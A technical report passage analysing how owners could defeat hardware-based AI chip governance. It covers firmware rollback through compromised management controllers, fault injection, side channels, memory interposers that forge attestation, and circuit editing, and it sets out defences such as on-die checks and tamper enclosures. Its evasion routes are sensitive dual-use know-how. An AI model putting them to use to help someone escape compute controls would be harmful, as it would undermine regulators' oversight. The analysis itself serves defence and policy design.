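A BMC can take over the host computer using its intended features. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's attack team tested BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. The team found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine exploits. Once it controlled the BMC, it used the remote console to change how the host booted and got a command line on the host without a password. It also wrote to the flash chip that holds the host's boot settings and turned off Secure Boot. A server's owner could do much of this without an exploit, because it already has the administrator's account.

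A management controller can best help an owner escape a license by loading GPU firmware from before the license scheme. If the die enforces a minimum firmware version, this only disables the owner's chip. If only the board enforces it, the owner may end up with a GPU that needs no license.

Attestation would reveal the old firmware without a report from the BMC, because the GPU measures its own firmware. However, the authorizer can respond only by refusing the next license, which the old firmware doesn't need. Attestation therefore deters only owners who want to avoid detection.

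Changing power settings gains the owner much less, because a license counts work rather than time. The exception is a voltage change sharp enough to make the die miscalculate. That is a physical attack on the die, though board firmware might help carry it out.

The BMC also reports the server's power use and temperature, which a regulator might want to use to check an owner's account of its workload. But an owner who controls the BMC could edit those readings. Readings from a power meter that the inspector controls would be better evidence.

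Compromised programmable logic (the CPLDs and FPGAs) can hold a GPU in reset indefinitely, and might also release it too early. The H100's rollback protection seems to depend on the external root of trust, so if a CPLD drives the reset line, altered logic could start the GPU before the root of trust has rejected old firmware. Whether this would work depends on each board's wiring, which makers rarely publish.

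### Parts that carry data

PCIe switches and retimers carry the traffic between the host and the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that showed how to reconstruct deep learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe traffic. Encryption makes this much harder.

A PCIe switch also decides which device a request reaches, so it can return false data that appears to come from another device. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for a governance device that sits in a spare PCIe slot and reads the GPU's memory. Components between the device and the GPU could send it data from a harmless workload while the GPU ran a different one. A retimer can do less because it sits on a single link.

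Long-lived keys are another weakness. According to NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025, Protected PCIe mode can't change its keys while a virtual machine is running. NVIDIA warns that an attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key, and advises users to restart the machine to get new keys. Under chip governance, the owner decides when to restart, so the die itself would need to limit how long it uses a key.

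An NVSwitch handles only traffic between GPUs. If that traffic is in plaintext, a compromised switch can copy a model's parameters, alter gradients or pass data to GPUs outside an approved group. In a rack, the switch tray also runs an operating system that an owner could attack. NVIDIA's August 2026 security update included the GB300's switch software, NVOS, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026).

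An inspector who treats every missing GPU or switch as an attack could accuse honest owners, because firmware faults can also make these devices disappear. NVIDIA's release notes warn that one version of its Hopper board firmware made a GPU or NVSwitch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when the power was turned off and on. The next version fixed the fault.

A compromised network card could copy a model out of the GPU's memory, or change training data after the host had recorded it, unless confidential mode blocks the card's direct access to that memory.

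NVIDIA has patched several flaws in these cards. In September 2025, heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities* reported a high-severity flaw in BlueField that let someone with local access to its management interface change the configuration. Patches were available, and heise online knew of no attacks. A flaw in the small controller for the ConnectX-8 on B300 boards could allow data tampering or denial of service, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-33242*.

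The host's operating system and boot firmware can do everything a PCIe switch can, and they also supply some of the GPU's firmware. The external root of trust protects only the flash memory, so it can't stop the host from sending an old version of that firmware. This is another reason to enforce the minimum version on the die.

The CPU is a separate case because workload claims rely on it to isolate the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that fixing flaws in that isolation requires timely firmware and microcode updates. An owner can decline to install these updates, so the verifier has to reject reports from CPUs with outdated firmware.

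### Component by function

In each cell of the table below, the first word applies to the die-only design and the second to the all-component design. "Breaks" means the owner can get a false result or escape a limit. "Denies" means the owner can only slow or stop the function.

The die-only entries assume a strong version of that design:

- The die holds the identity key and enforces a minimum firmware version.
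- The GPUs hold the keys for their links and count the data that leaves the approved group.
- For workload claims, the scheme also trusts the CPU to isolate a virtual machine whose software the verifier has checked.

The all-component entries assume that the links carry plaintext, as NVLink does in Protected PCIe, and that roots of trust outside the GPU die enforce firmware versions. They also assume that the compromised part still passes attestation, for example because an attacker took it over after startup.

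| Compromised part | Location check | License | Workload claim | Cluster limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC or GPU-board controller (HMC) | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| Programmable logic | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| PCIe switch | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| Retimer | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
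| NVSwitch | No effect / no effect | No effect / no effect | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| Network card | Denies / denies | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| Host boot firmware and operating system | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks | Denies / breaks |
| Host CPU | Denies / denies | Denies / breaks | Breaks / breaks | Denies / breaks |

A compromise causes a break in one of the 32 cells under the die-only design and in 22 under the all-component design. This comparison overstates the weakness of the all-component design, because attestation would often catch the compromise, and the authorizer could then withhold the server's next license. A scheme could also use both designs, in which case the first word in each cell would apply and the reports from other parts would be extra evidence.

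All six broken license cells involve old GPU firmware. The BMC can write it to flash memory, programmable logic can start the GPU before a check finishes, and the host can send it over PCIe. A PCIe switch or retimer could swap it in on the way. These six cells would also be broken under the die-only design if the die didn't enforce a minimum firmware version. On current evidence, the H100 die doesn't enforce one.

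The retimer's entries describe worst cases. A real retimer probably has too little memory to swap a whole firmware image. It also can't add GPUs to a cluster by itself, since it has only two ends. But if GPUs announce their identities in plaintext, it could make an unapproved neighbor look like an approved one.

The management controller's entry for the cluster limit depends on whether the NVSwitch enforces that limit. If it does, a controller that can update and restart the switch could load older firmware that lacks the limit. Programmable logic could do the same by letting the switch start before a check finishes. In the die-only design the GPUs enforce the limit, so changing the switch's firmware only risks cutting the GPUs off from one another.

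Some design choices would change the die-only entries. Keeping the location key in the motherboard's TPM would break the location check. If the NVSwitch added up gradients, a compromised switch would break both the workload claim and the cluster limit. If the die didn't count the data it sent over PCIe, a compromised host could break the cluster limit.

An attacker other than the owner could also use a compromised component to deny service. For example, a rival who broke into a compliant data center's management controllers could make its GPUs miss location checks or run out of licenses, so the owner would appear to be breaking the rules. The regulator would need a way for owners to report a break-in and prove their compliance afterwards, perhaps through an inspection.

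### Login flaws in management controllers

The best-known recent case is CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC management firmware that lets a remote attacker get past the login. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. Lee's *AMI BMC Flaw* reports that an exploit worked against servers from HPE, Asus and ASRockRack, and gave access to all the management controller's remote features.

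Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that AMI's patch for a login bypass in 2023 fixed that problem but led to a new, similar vulnerability.

CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the AMI flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, citing evidence of active attacks. Federal agencies had until July 16 to apply AMI's mitigations, or stop using the product if none were available, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice doesn't identify the attackers or their targets.

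In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) described another login flaw, this one in Cisco's management controller, that let a remote attacker change any user's password, including an administrator's.

In July, the security company Lava reported on 36,872 management controllers reachable from the public internet. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that 24,650 of them gave out a value computed from a password before login, so an attacker could test guesses offline. Lava recovered the factory passwords of two current Supermicro servers at a US provider of GPU machines, and the provider then closed the exposure. The weakness is in the IPMI 2.0 management standard and has no patch, according to a Dell advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed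 BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. One lets an attacker log in as any user on OpenBMC, a shared open-source project that NVIDIA uses on its BlueField cards. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports Moore's estimate that an attacker could now get into about a third of the controllers on companies' internal networks without cracking a password, compared with 12% before his findings. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) gave more detail on the OpenBMC flaws and rated them critical.

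Flaws that let an attacker bypass the password matter most to honest owners. An owner that wants to cheat already has a login, so it gains little from them. Flaws that require an administrator's account are more useful to it, yet they get lower severity scores because they require that account. A regulator who used the scores to decide which patches to demand first would get the order wrong.

### Flaws that help an owner

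Supermicro's management controllers verify a signature before they install new firmware, but on some boards an attacker could change parts of the image without invalidating the signature. The check relied on a list of the signed parts that was stored in the image itself, where an attacker could edit it. NVIDIA's attack team found the first flaw of this kind. Supermicro issued a patch in January 2025, which researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed.

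*Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the bypass and a similar flaw in another Supermicro board. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could use either flaw to install altered firmware that survives a restart. The Hacker News (2025) reports severity scores of 6.6 for the first flaw and 6.4 for the second, while Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates the first at 7.2. CISA knew of no exploitation of the first flaw when it assessed it in September 2025, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025).

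Binarly then bypassed the fixes for both, and Supermicro released another round in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the new firmware for two boards and concluded that it fixed the vulnerabilities and blocked downgrades. The repair had taken more than a year. He also noted that Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, and that on one board the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker with full control could bypass them. An owner might well have that control.

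Whether attestation would have caught the altered firmware depends on what it measured. Ivanov found that the controller on one of the boards checks only its bootloader at startup, not the kernel (the core of its operating system), so a report based on that check would have missed his altered kernel. An external root of trust that hashed the whole flash chip would have caught it. Attesting only the firmware version wouldn't have helped, because the vulnerable firmware on the other board was the latest release when Binarly tested it.

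NVIDIA's GPU-board controller (the HMC) has had the same weakness in two product generations. On eight-GPU Hopper boards, someone with administrator access to the BMC could gain administrator access to the HMC, and from there possibly run code and tamper with data. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* reported this in March 2025, and heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* noted that an update had fixed the flaw.

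In September 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the GB200, GB300 and B300 with the same description as the Hopper flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) lists the affected versions, which include an early development release for the GB300. NVIDIA issued a fix, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025). The Hopper flaw has a severity score of 8.1 in Mondoo's *CVE-2024-0114*, and the later one has 6.7 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025). The Hopper score is higher partly because it includes harm beyond the controller.

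The flaw is a moderate problem for a cloud customer, since the attacker must already control the BMC. Under chip governance, the owner always controls the BMC, so the flaw gives the owner control of the HMC too. A scheme that relied on the HMC to report on the GPU board or enforce firmware versions would have failed on any machine whose owner skipped the update.

The table below compares what the two kinds of protection would have done in each case.

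| Flaw | Would attestation have shown it? | Would end-to-end cryptography have made it harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Login flaws in AMI, Cisco, OpenBMC and IPMI controllers | Not the break-in itself, only a later change to stored firmware | Yes for data between chips, but the intruder could still shut down the server |
| Supermicro firmware checks | Yes, if a separate chip hashed all the firmware | Yes for data between chips, but the owner could still offer the GPU old firmware |
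| Access from the BMC to NVIDIA's HMC | Probably not, if the owner changed only running memory | Same as for Supermicro |
| BlueField and ConnectX-8 flaws | Only if the report covered the changed setting | Yes for GPU data that the card carries as ciphertext, but the card could still drop it |

Encryption would have limited the damage from all of these flaws even before anyone knew about them, whereas attestation would have helped mainly after they were disclosed.

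### Flaws in the accelerator itself

Neither design avoids flaws in the GPU's own firmware. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* describes an error in the boot firmware of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debug access. The flaw's severity score is only 4.2, and the stated consequence is denial of service. But debug access can sometimes let people inspect or change what firmware does, which is worrying on a chip meant to enforce a license against its owner. End-to-end cryptography wouldn't help, since the GPU holds both the keys and the decrypted data.

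Attestation might not have helped at first either. Exploit Intel lists Blackwell board firmware up to version 1.2.0 as affected, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed that same version for Blackwell's confidential mode. A regulator that adopted NVIDIA's list as its standard that month would have approved the flawed firmware.

Once NVIDIA released corrected firmware, the authorizer could force the update by refusing new licenses to GPUs that reported the old version. This would not affect an owner who had already used the flaw to bypass the license check.

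## Physical attacks on the die from an untrusted board

A die-only design leaves the owner few parts to attack, but the owner physically possesses all of them. The board supplies the die's power, reference clock and often firmware, and the owner controls the die's temperature. Encryption and signatures do little to stop physical attacks, because the owner can disturb the circuit that checks a message without altering the message.

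Digital logic gives correct answers only within limits. A signal has to get through a chain of transistors before the next tick of the clock, so the chip needs

delay(*V*, *T*) < 1 / *f*

where *V* is the supply voltage, *T* the temperature and *f* the clock frequency. At 2 GHz the signal has half a nanosecond. Lower voltage slows the transistors, and a faster clock leaves them less time. If the signal arrives late, the chip may store a wrong bit and carry on. Manufacturers leave a margin for ordinary variation, but an owner can deliberately go beyond it.

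An owner could disturb a chip so that it makes a mistake (fault injection), measure it closely enough to work out a key (a side-channel attack), place a device on the wires to its memory (an interposer), or open the package and change the circuit.

### Making the chip miscalculate

Secure boot comes down to a yes-or-no check of a signature, which makes it an obvious target. Petrie and Aarne warn that on a chip without protection, a brief voltage disturbance can make an invalid signature pass. An owner who did this to a GPU could run firmware with no license check. Requiring a minimum firmware version wouldn't help, because the same kind of fault could disturb the version check.

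The GPU might still report the altered firmware when it attests, but the owner could try to disturb the measurement too.

An attacker doesn't always need to touch the die. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov et al., 2026) showed that electromagnetic pulses from outside the chip could corrupt the data an AI model was using on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin and Thor without crashing the system. These are small processors for robots and similar devices, with their memory in separate packages on the board. The memory was encrypted but had no integrity check, so the processor couldn't detect the corruption. Nobody seems to have published a comparable result for a data-center GPU such as the H100 or B200.

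### Measuring the chip while it signs

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data it processes. If the chip uses a secret key many times, an attacker can measure them each time and average the results until a pattern emerges. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of the number of measurements, so 10,000 measurements can reveal a signal 100 times weaker than one measurement could.

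Requiring a chip to prove its location makes physical attacks easier in one respect, because the chip signs a new nonce whenever someone asks, and the owner can ask as often as it likes. The die could limit the number of signatures per day, since an honest owner needs few.

Designers can reduce the leak with circuits that take the same time and draw the same power whatever the key is. O'Gara and colleagues note that attacks using machine learning have defeated some established defenses. Gu and colleagues cite a 2022 study of electromagnetic side channels on NVIDIA GPUs, but there is no public evidence that anyone has recovered a GPU's identity key this way. License checks avoid the problem if the die holds only the authorizer's public key, which isn't secret.

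### Interposers on the CPU's memory

A server CPU keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into sockets on the motherboard, so an owner can put an interposer between a module and its socket. Confidential computing is supposed to defeat interposers by encrypting the memory, but three attacks published in 2025 got around the encryption. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, compares the first two. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarize their own work on the third.

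| Attack | Research groups | Memory | Protection attacked | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 | Broke confidentiality and attestation |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Read, altered or replayed protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Recovered Intel attestation keys and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

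SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, the form GPU confidential computing uses. Before TEE.fail, a published estimate put the cost of the attack equipment at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts.

All three attacks exploit the same choice in the encryption. In simplified form, the CPU encrypts a block of data *P* as

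*C* = AES(*K*, *P* ⊕ *t*) ⊕ *t*

where *t* depends on the block's address in memory. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. AES-GCM, which protects the link to the GPU, avoids this by using a new IV for each message. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the memory traffic. They can't decrypt it, but they can recognize repeated values, and some of the values that signing software loads depend on the key. This worked even against signing code written to take the same time for every key.

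Battering RAM goes further and redirects memory requests, so the CPU may read old or altered data. KU Leuven puts the cost of its interposer at under 50 euros. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check the memory when the machine starts. The Hacker News reports that the new interposer behaves normally during startup and redirects addresses only after a switch is flipped.

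Better encryption exists, but it is slower. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs changed *t* on every write, so writing the same data again produced different ciphertext, but it protected at most 512 MB, compared with 1 TB for the server version. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the PC version partly for performance reasons, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the encryption engine in current CPUs.

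### What this did to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key that certifies the keys used to sign a CPU's attestation reports. They took it from a machine that Intel's own system rated fully up to date, and could then use it to sign a false report that any software was running in a protected virtual machine.

The software that checks the GPU runs in that virtual machine, so a forged CPU report also undermines the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, and ran workloads with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. SecurityWeek describes this as extracting attestation keys that can compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing, but the researchers say the keys were Intel's and that they did not have to break any NVIDIA key.

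These attacks affect workload claims most, because those claims depend on the CPU, and an owner could forge them with equipment costing less than one accelerator. I don't think a regulator should accept such a claim from a current Intel or AMD server that the owner can open, unless something independent of the CPU supports it. License checks, location checks and cluster limits on the GPU die don't use the CPU's key, so these attacks don't affect them.

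Chuang and colleagues report that some services have responded by accepting only CPUs in known, physically secure sites. That helps a customer who trusts the site, but under chip governance the site belongs to the chips' owner. A list of registered CPUs would at least stop one stolen key from being used for machines that aren't on the list.

### What the vendors promise

Intel wrote in *TEE.fail*, a notice published on October 28, 2025, that the research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD published *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* the same day and gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had responded the same way to the Battering RAM team's memory-redirection report.

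AMD sometimes fixes physical attacks that fall outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that could let someone with physical access run code on the CPU's security processor. AMD released firmware mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. A vendor may be more willing to fix an attack when it can do so in firmware.

In an August 2025 NVIDIA white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, and explain that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. But NVIDIA relies on the CPU vendor's encryption to protect data in host memory. Its goal therefore covers an attack that Intel and AMD both exclude, and TEE.fail showed two and a half months later that the CPUs didn't stop it. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published a response.

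The white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and NVIDIA does not appear to have claimed since then that its hardware resists them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single security domain across the 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs of the company's newest rack. This describes how much hardware the protection covers, and a regulator shouldn't read it as a claim that the rack resists tampering. The interposer studies tested Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether the Vera CPU's memory encryption has the same weakness.

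### Inside the accelerator's package

The GPU's own memory is much harder to reach. More than a thousand fine data wires connect each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the die inside the package. There is no socket where an owner could insert a device, and probing the wires could ruin the chip.

However, HBM is unencrypted, so an attacker who did get a probe onto those wires wouldn't have to break any encryption. Host memory is easier to probe but has weak encryption. Encrypting HBM would add a second barrier, at the roughly 11% overhead that Petrie and Aarne estimated, but only if designers avoided the repeated ciphertexts that undermined the CPUs' memory encryption.

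An attacker can also edit the die with a focused ion beam, cutting connections or depositing new ones, for example to bypass a license check. Chipmakers use these beams to find faults in their own products, so any country with an advanced chip industry has people trained to use them. O'Gara and colleagues report that the beams and the electron microscopes used to image circuits are getting cheaper.

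Smaller features make a chip harder to edit. According to Petrie, features on chips made with processes below 7 nm are smaller than the resolution of gallium ion beams, the most common type. He doesn't claim that this stops every type of ion beam. Larger chips with more metal layers also give an attacker more to search, although O'Gara and colleagues point out that the same complexity makes it harder for an inspector to find a malicious change.

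### The price of unlocking a chip

Breaking one chip in a laboratory tells a regulator little unless the attacker can repeat it cheaply. If developing the method costs *F*, applying it to each chip costs *v*, and the owner has *N* chips, the average cost per chip is

*c* = *F* / *N* + *v*

The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the cost changes.

| Development cost | Cost to attack each chip | Number of chips | Average cost per chip |
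|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1,000 | 10,000 | $2,000 |
| $10 million | $20,000 | 10,000 | $21,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000 | 100 | $101,000 |
| $10 million | $20,000 | 100 | $120,000 |

Spread over 10,000 chips, the laboratory adds only $1,000 to the cost of each one. A defense that doubles the development cost therefore adds another $1,000 per chip, while one that requires $20,000 of skilled work on every chip adds $19,000. With 100 chips, development is most of the cost, so a small smuggler would probably have to buy the method from somebody else.

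Failed attacks also add to the owner's costs. Suppose each chip is worth $30,000 and the attack destroys one in five. If the work costs $1,000 a chip, an owner who attacks 10,000 chips spends $20 million on the laboratory and the work, and loses another $60 million in ruined chips. The attack then costs $10,000 for each of the 8,000 chips that still work, instead of $2,000 if none were destroyed. This is a good reason to put security circuits right next to logic the chip needs, as Petrie proposes, so that tampering with them is more likely to ruin the chip.

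Attacks that need skilled work take time. If each chip takes two days at a workstation, 50 workstations would need 400 days to get through 10,000 chips. During that time, a regulator might notice, and the chips would lose value.

### Breaks that spread

The formula assumes that the owner has to attack every chip it wants to use, which isn't always true. In an extreme case, the blockchain network Secret shared one master key among all its participants. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a single machine, which let them obtain the master key and read the whole network's confidential data.

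Governance schemes could have similar weaknesses:

- A license check with no secret on the die has to be defeated on each chip.
- A stolen location key covers one chip, provided the verifier notices when two chips use the same key.
- A stolen CPU key could support false workload claims for many servers unless the verifier ties each key to one machine.
- A broken GPU in an approved cluster could pass the group's data to unapproved chips.

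The last case can greatly reduce the cost. If an owner has 10,000 chips in approved groups of 72 and needs to break only one chip in each group, that means attacking 139 chips. With the $10 million laboratory and $20,000 per attack, the total is $12.78 million, or about $1,280 per chip owned, instead of $21,000. This is a lower limit because one chip's bandwidth might be too little to connect the groups into a useful training cluster.

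An attack carried out in software can take almost no extra effort to repeat. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server CPUs without physical access, by exploiting flaws in the firmware decryption and the fuse controller. Each CPU has its own secret, but the same software could extract it from any vulnerable machine. An attacker could also study one GPU in a laboratory, find a firmware bug, and exploit it on thousands of others without opening them.

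### Defenses on the die

**Per-chip keys.** If every chip has its own secret, extracting one chip's secret doesn't unlock the others. Petrie also suggests using different authorization keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen authorizer key covers only one batch. Unique keys don't raise the cost of repeating a cheap attack on other chips, as the AMD case shows.

A physical unclonable function is a circuit that makes a key from a repeatable pattern created by manufacturing differences between chips, such as which way a chip's memory cells settle when the power comes on. The key exists only while the chip is running, so an attacker can't read it from fuses under a microscope. But the chip still has to use the key, which leaves side-channel attacks possible. The GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel measured come from the same kind of variation, but they identify a chip to a verifier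 and don't give it a secret.

**Glitch detectors** are circuits that detect abnormal voltage or timing. Petrie proposes that they reset the license allowance when they detect an attack. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and its power use changes sharply during normal work, so the detector has to tolerate large disturbances. If each chip had one false alarm a year, a fleet of 10,000 would have about 27 a day, and each could interrupt a training run until a new license arrived.

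Petrie's design uses thousands of security blocks so that an attacker has to succeed many times. How much this helps depends on whether a failed attempt resets the blocks already opened. Suppose a fault opens a block one time in ten. Opening 1,000 blocks with a single disturbance would be practically impossible if they behaved independently. But if each block stays open once the attacker succeeds, the attacker can work through them one at a time and needs about 10,000 attempts, which a machine might make automatically. A detected fault should therefore reset every block on the die, although this makes false alarms more disruptive. Petrie also proposes randomizing when each block makes its check, because a drop in the supply voltage could otherwise affect many blocks at once.

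Nertney and Mandakolathur also explain that NVIDIA disables JTAG, a standard debugging port, while the GPU is in confidential mode. That suits a customer who wants confidential mode on, but under a license scheme the owner could turn the mode off, so the port has to stay locked in every mode.

### Would attesting the whole board reveal the attack?

Usually it wouldn't, because most physical attacks don't change any component's firmware.

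| Physical attack | Would attestation from every component reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Voltage or clock fault from added equipment | No, unless the die detects the fault and reports it |
| Voltage fault caused by altered controller firmware | Yes, if the controller measures that firmware; many voltage regulators can't report |
| Electromagnetic fault | No |
| Side-channel measurement | No |
| Interposer on host memory | No; the TEE.fail machine was rated up to date |
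| Interposer on the wires to flash memory | Not if an external root of trust makes the report; possibly if the die measures the firmware it runs |
| Circuit editing | No, because the firmware hashes stay the same |
| Replacing a chip with another | Yes, if the verifier has a record of the original's key and the owner can't relay the challenge |

Attestation restricts how an owner can carry out some of these attacks. An owner who can't alter the management controller's firmware without leaving a trace may have to attach equipment to every board, which raises *v*. That gain is modest, and inspectors might achieve more for the same money by opening a sample of servers, because an interposer under a memory module is visible.

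### Could any die withstand a state?

Specialists disagree about how much protection on-die measures can provide. O'Gara and colleagues call for chips that can resist attacks by states, which they think will take substantial research. Much of the work on tamper resistance concerns smart cards and small controllers, which draw little power. Nobody has tested those methods extensively on chips like those used to train AI. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without access to such chips could start with FPGAs.

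Petrie is more optimistic about raising the cost, although he designed his off-switch mainly to stop a secret private project. A state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses. He suggests dismantling and imaging a random sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. This would help against sabotage in the factory, but not against a state that attacks its chips after delivery.

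Against an owner who attacks openly, Petrie and Aarne would add a physical enclosure that disables the accelerator before the attack succeeds.

The interposer results are a reason to doubt arguments that physical attacks are too difficult. One estimate of the cost was more than 170 times too high, and vendors had less reason to test for these attacks because they had excluded them from their threat models. The results may not carry over to the die, since a memory socket is the easiest target in the server and no comparable attack on an advanced accelerator die is public. However, an attack by a state might not become public.

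I would treat a well-designed die as a way to make each chip expensive to unlock. At $21,000 a chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $210 million. That would deter most companies and smugglers, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay it. A regulator planning for such a government should assume that the limits will eventually fail and estimate how many chips the government could unlock each month.

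## Enclosing the board and trusting an added processor

Many physical attacks start with access to the hardware, for example to insert an interposer under a memory module. A secure enclosure is a shell that reveals tampering or reacts to it. If the shell works, the parts inside don't have to attest. An inspector checks them once, closes the shell, and afterwards checks only the shell. The shell covers even the voltage regulators, clock chips and wiring.

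However, a shell that blocks physical access can still let messages through. The owner still has the administrator's password for the management controller, so if that controller's network port passes through the shell, the owner can load new firmware without touching a seal. The designer has to lock the firmware before closing the shell, or route every cable through a trusted processor. Power also has to pass through the shell, and an owner could use it to disturb the chips, so the voltage regulators and glitch detectors belong inside.

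An enclosure around a whole server also covers the CPU's memory sockets. That would block the cheap interposers that undermine workload claims.

### How an enclosure detects a breach

Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark that an inspector can find. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, so it should be quicker to build. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that an owner could defeat the seals across a large share of a data center unnoticed.

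A rough calculation supports random inspections. Suppose an owner has opened 5% of a large fleet of servers and an inspector examines 60 at random. If every breach leaves a visible mark, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the owner can hide half of the breaches, the chance is still about 78%. This risk deters an owner who wants to keep the breaches secret, but not one who openly stops letting inspectors in.

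A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering by itself. The usual sensor is a fine conductor that winds through the wall. Drilling or cutting the wall changes the conductor's resistance or capacitance, and a monitoring circuit detects the change. Another method measures how radio waves travel inside the enclosure, though researchers had tested only metal probes on the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the system running when the owner cuts the power.

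The response depends on what the scheme has to prevent. Erasing the keys protects secret data and stops a breached accelerator from signing further claims. It wouldn't necessarily enforce a license, because a chip can check licenses with a public key alone and might keep running after it lost its secrets. Against an overt owner, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the owner reaches the license check. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

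- Capacitors that discharge into the chip and burn out critical circuits. This could work on existing accelerators.
- Antifuses, which are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. The chip would need thousands or millions of them and a design that stops working once they close.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on the surface of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

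An enclosure can also work as a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from the electrical pattern of a mesh in the wall, so damaging the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but rebuilding the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors react in milliseconds. To stop an owner who tampers openly, the maker would have to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. An owner who obtained one decrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could then use it on every chip.

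A destructive tamper response makes false alarms expensive. Assuming each enclosure has one false alarm in 1,000 years, a fleet of 80,000 accelerators would lose about 80 a year. At $30,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million, or 0.1% of the fleet's value. The greater danger is that somebody triggers the response on purpose. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore keep the tamper response separate from the processor that checks the rules, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

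Small devices already have strong enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM module had been broken. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

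This is why Petrie and colleagues gave up part of the original idea for their scheme. David Dalrymple, a co-author of their report, had imagined a device that enforced agreed rules without revealing its location or owner to any authority. That would require almost flawless tamper protection. The report concludes that early versions will need occasional inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations.

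### From one chip to a whole building

An enclosure can surround a single chip or an entire data center. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and deploy, because they need less adapting to each accelerator. The table applies their comparison to the servers described earlier.

| Boundary | Attack surface | Cooling | Repair | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
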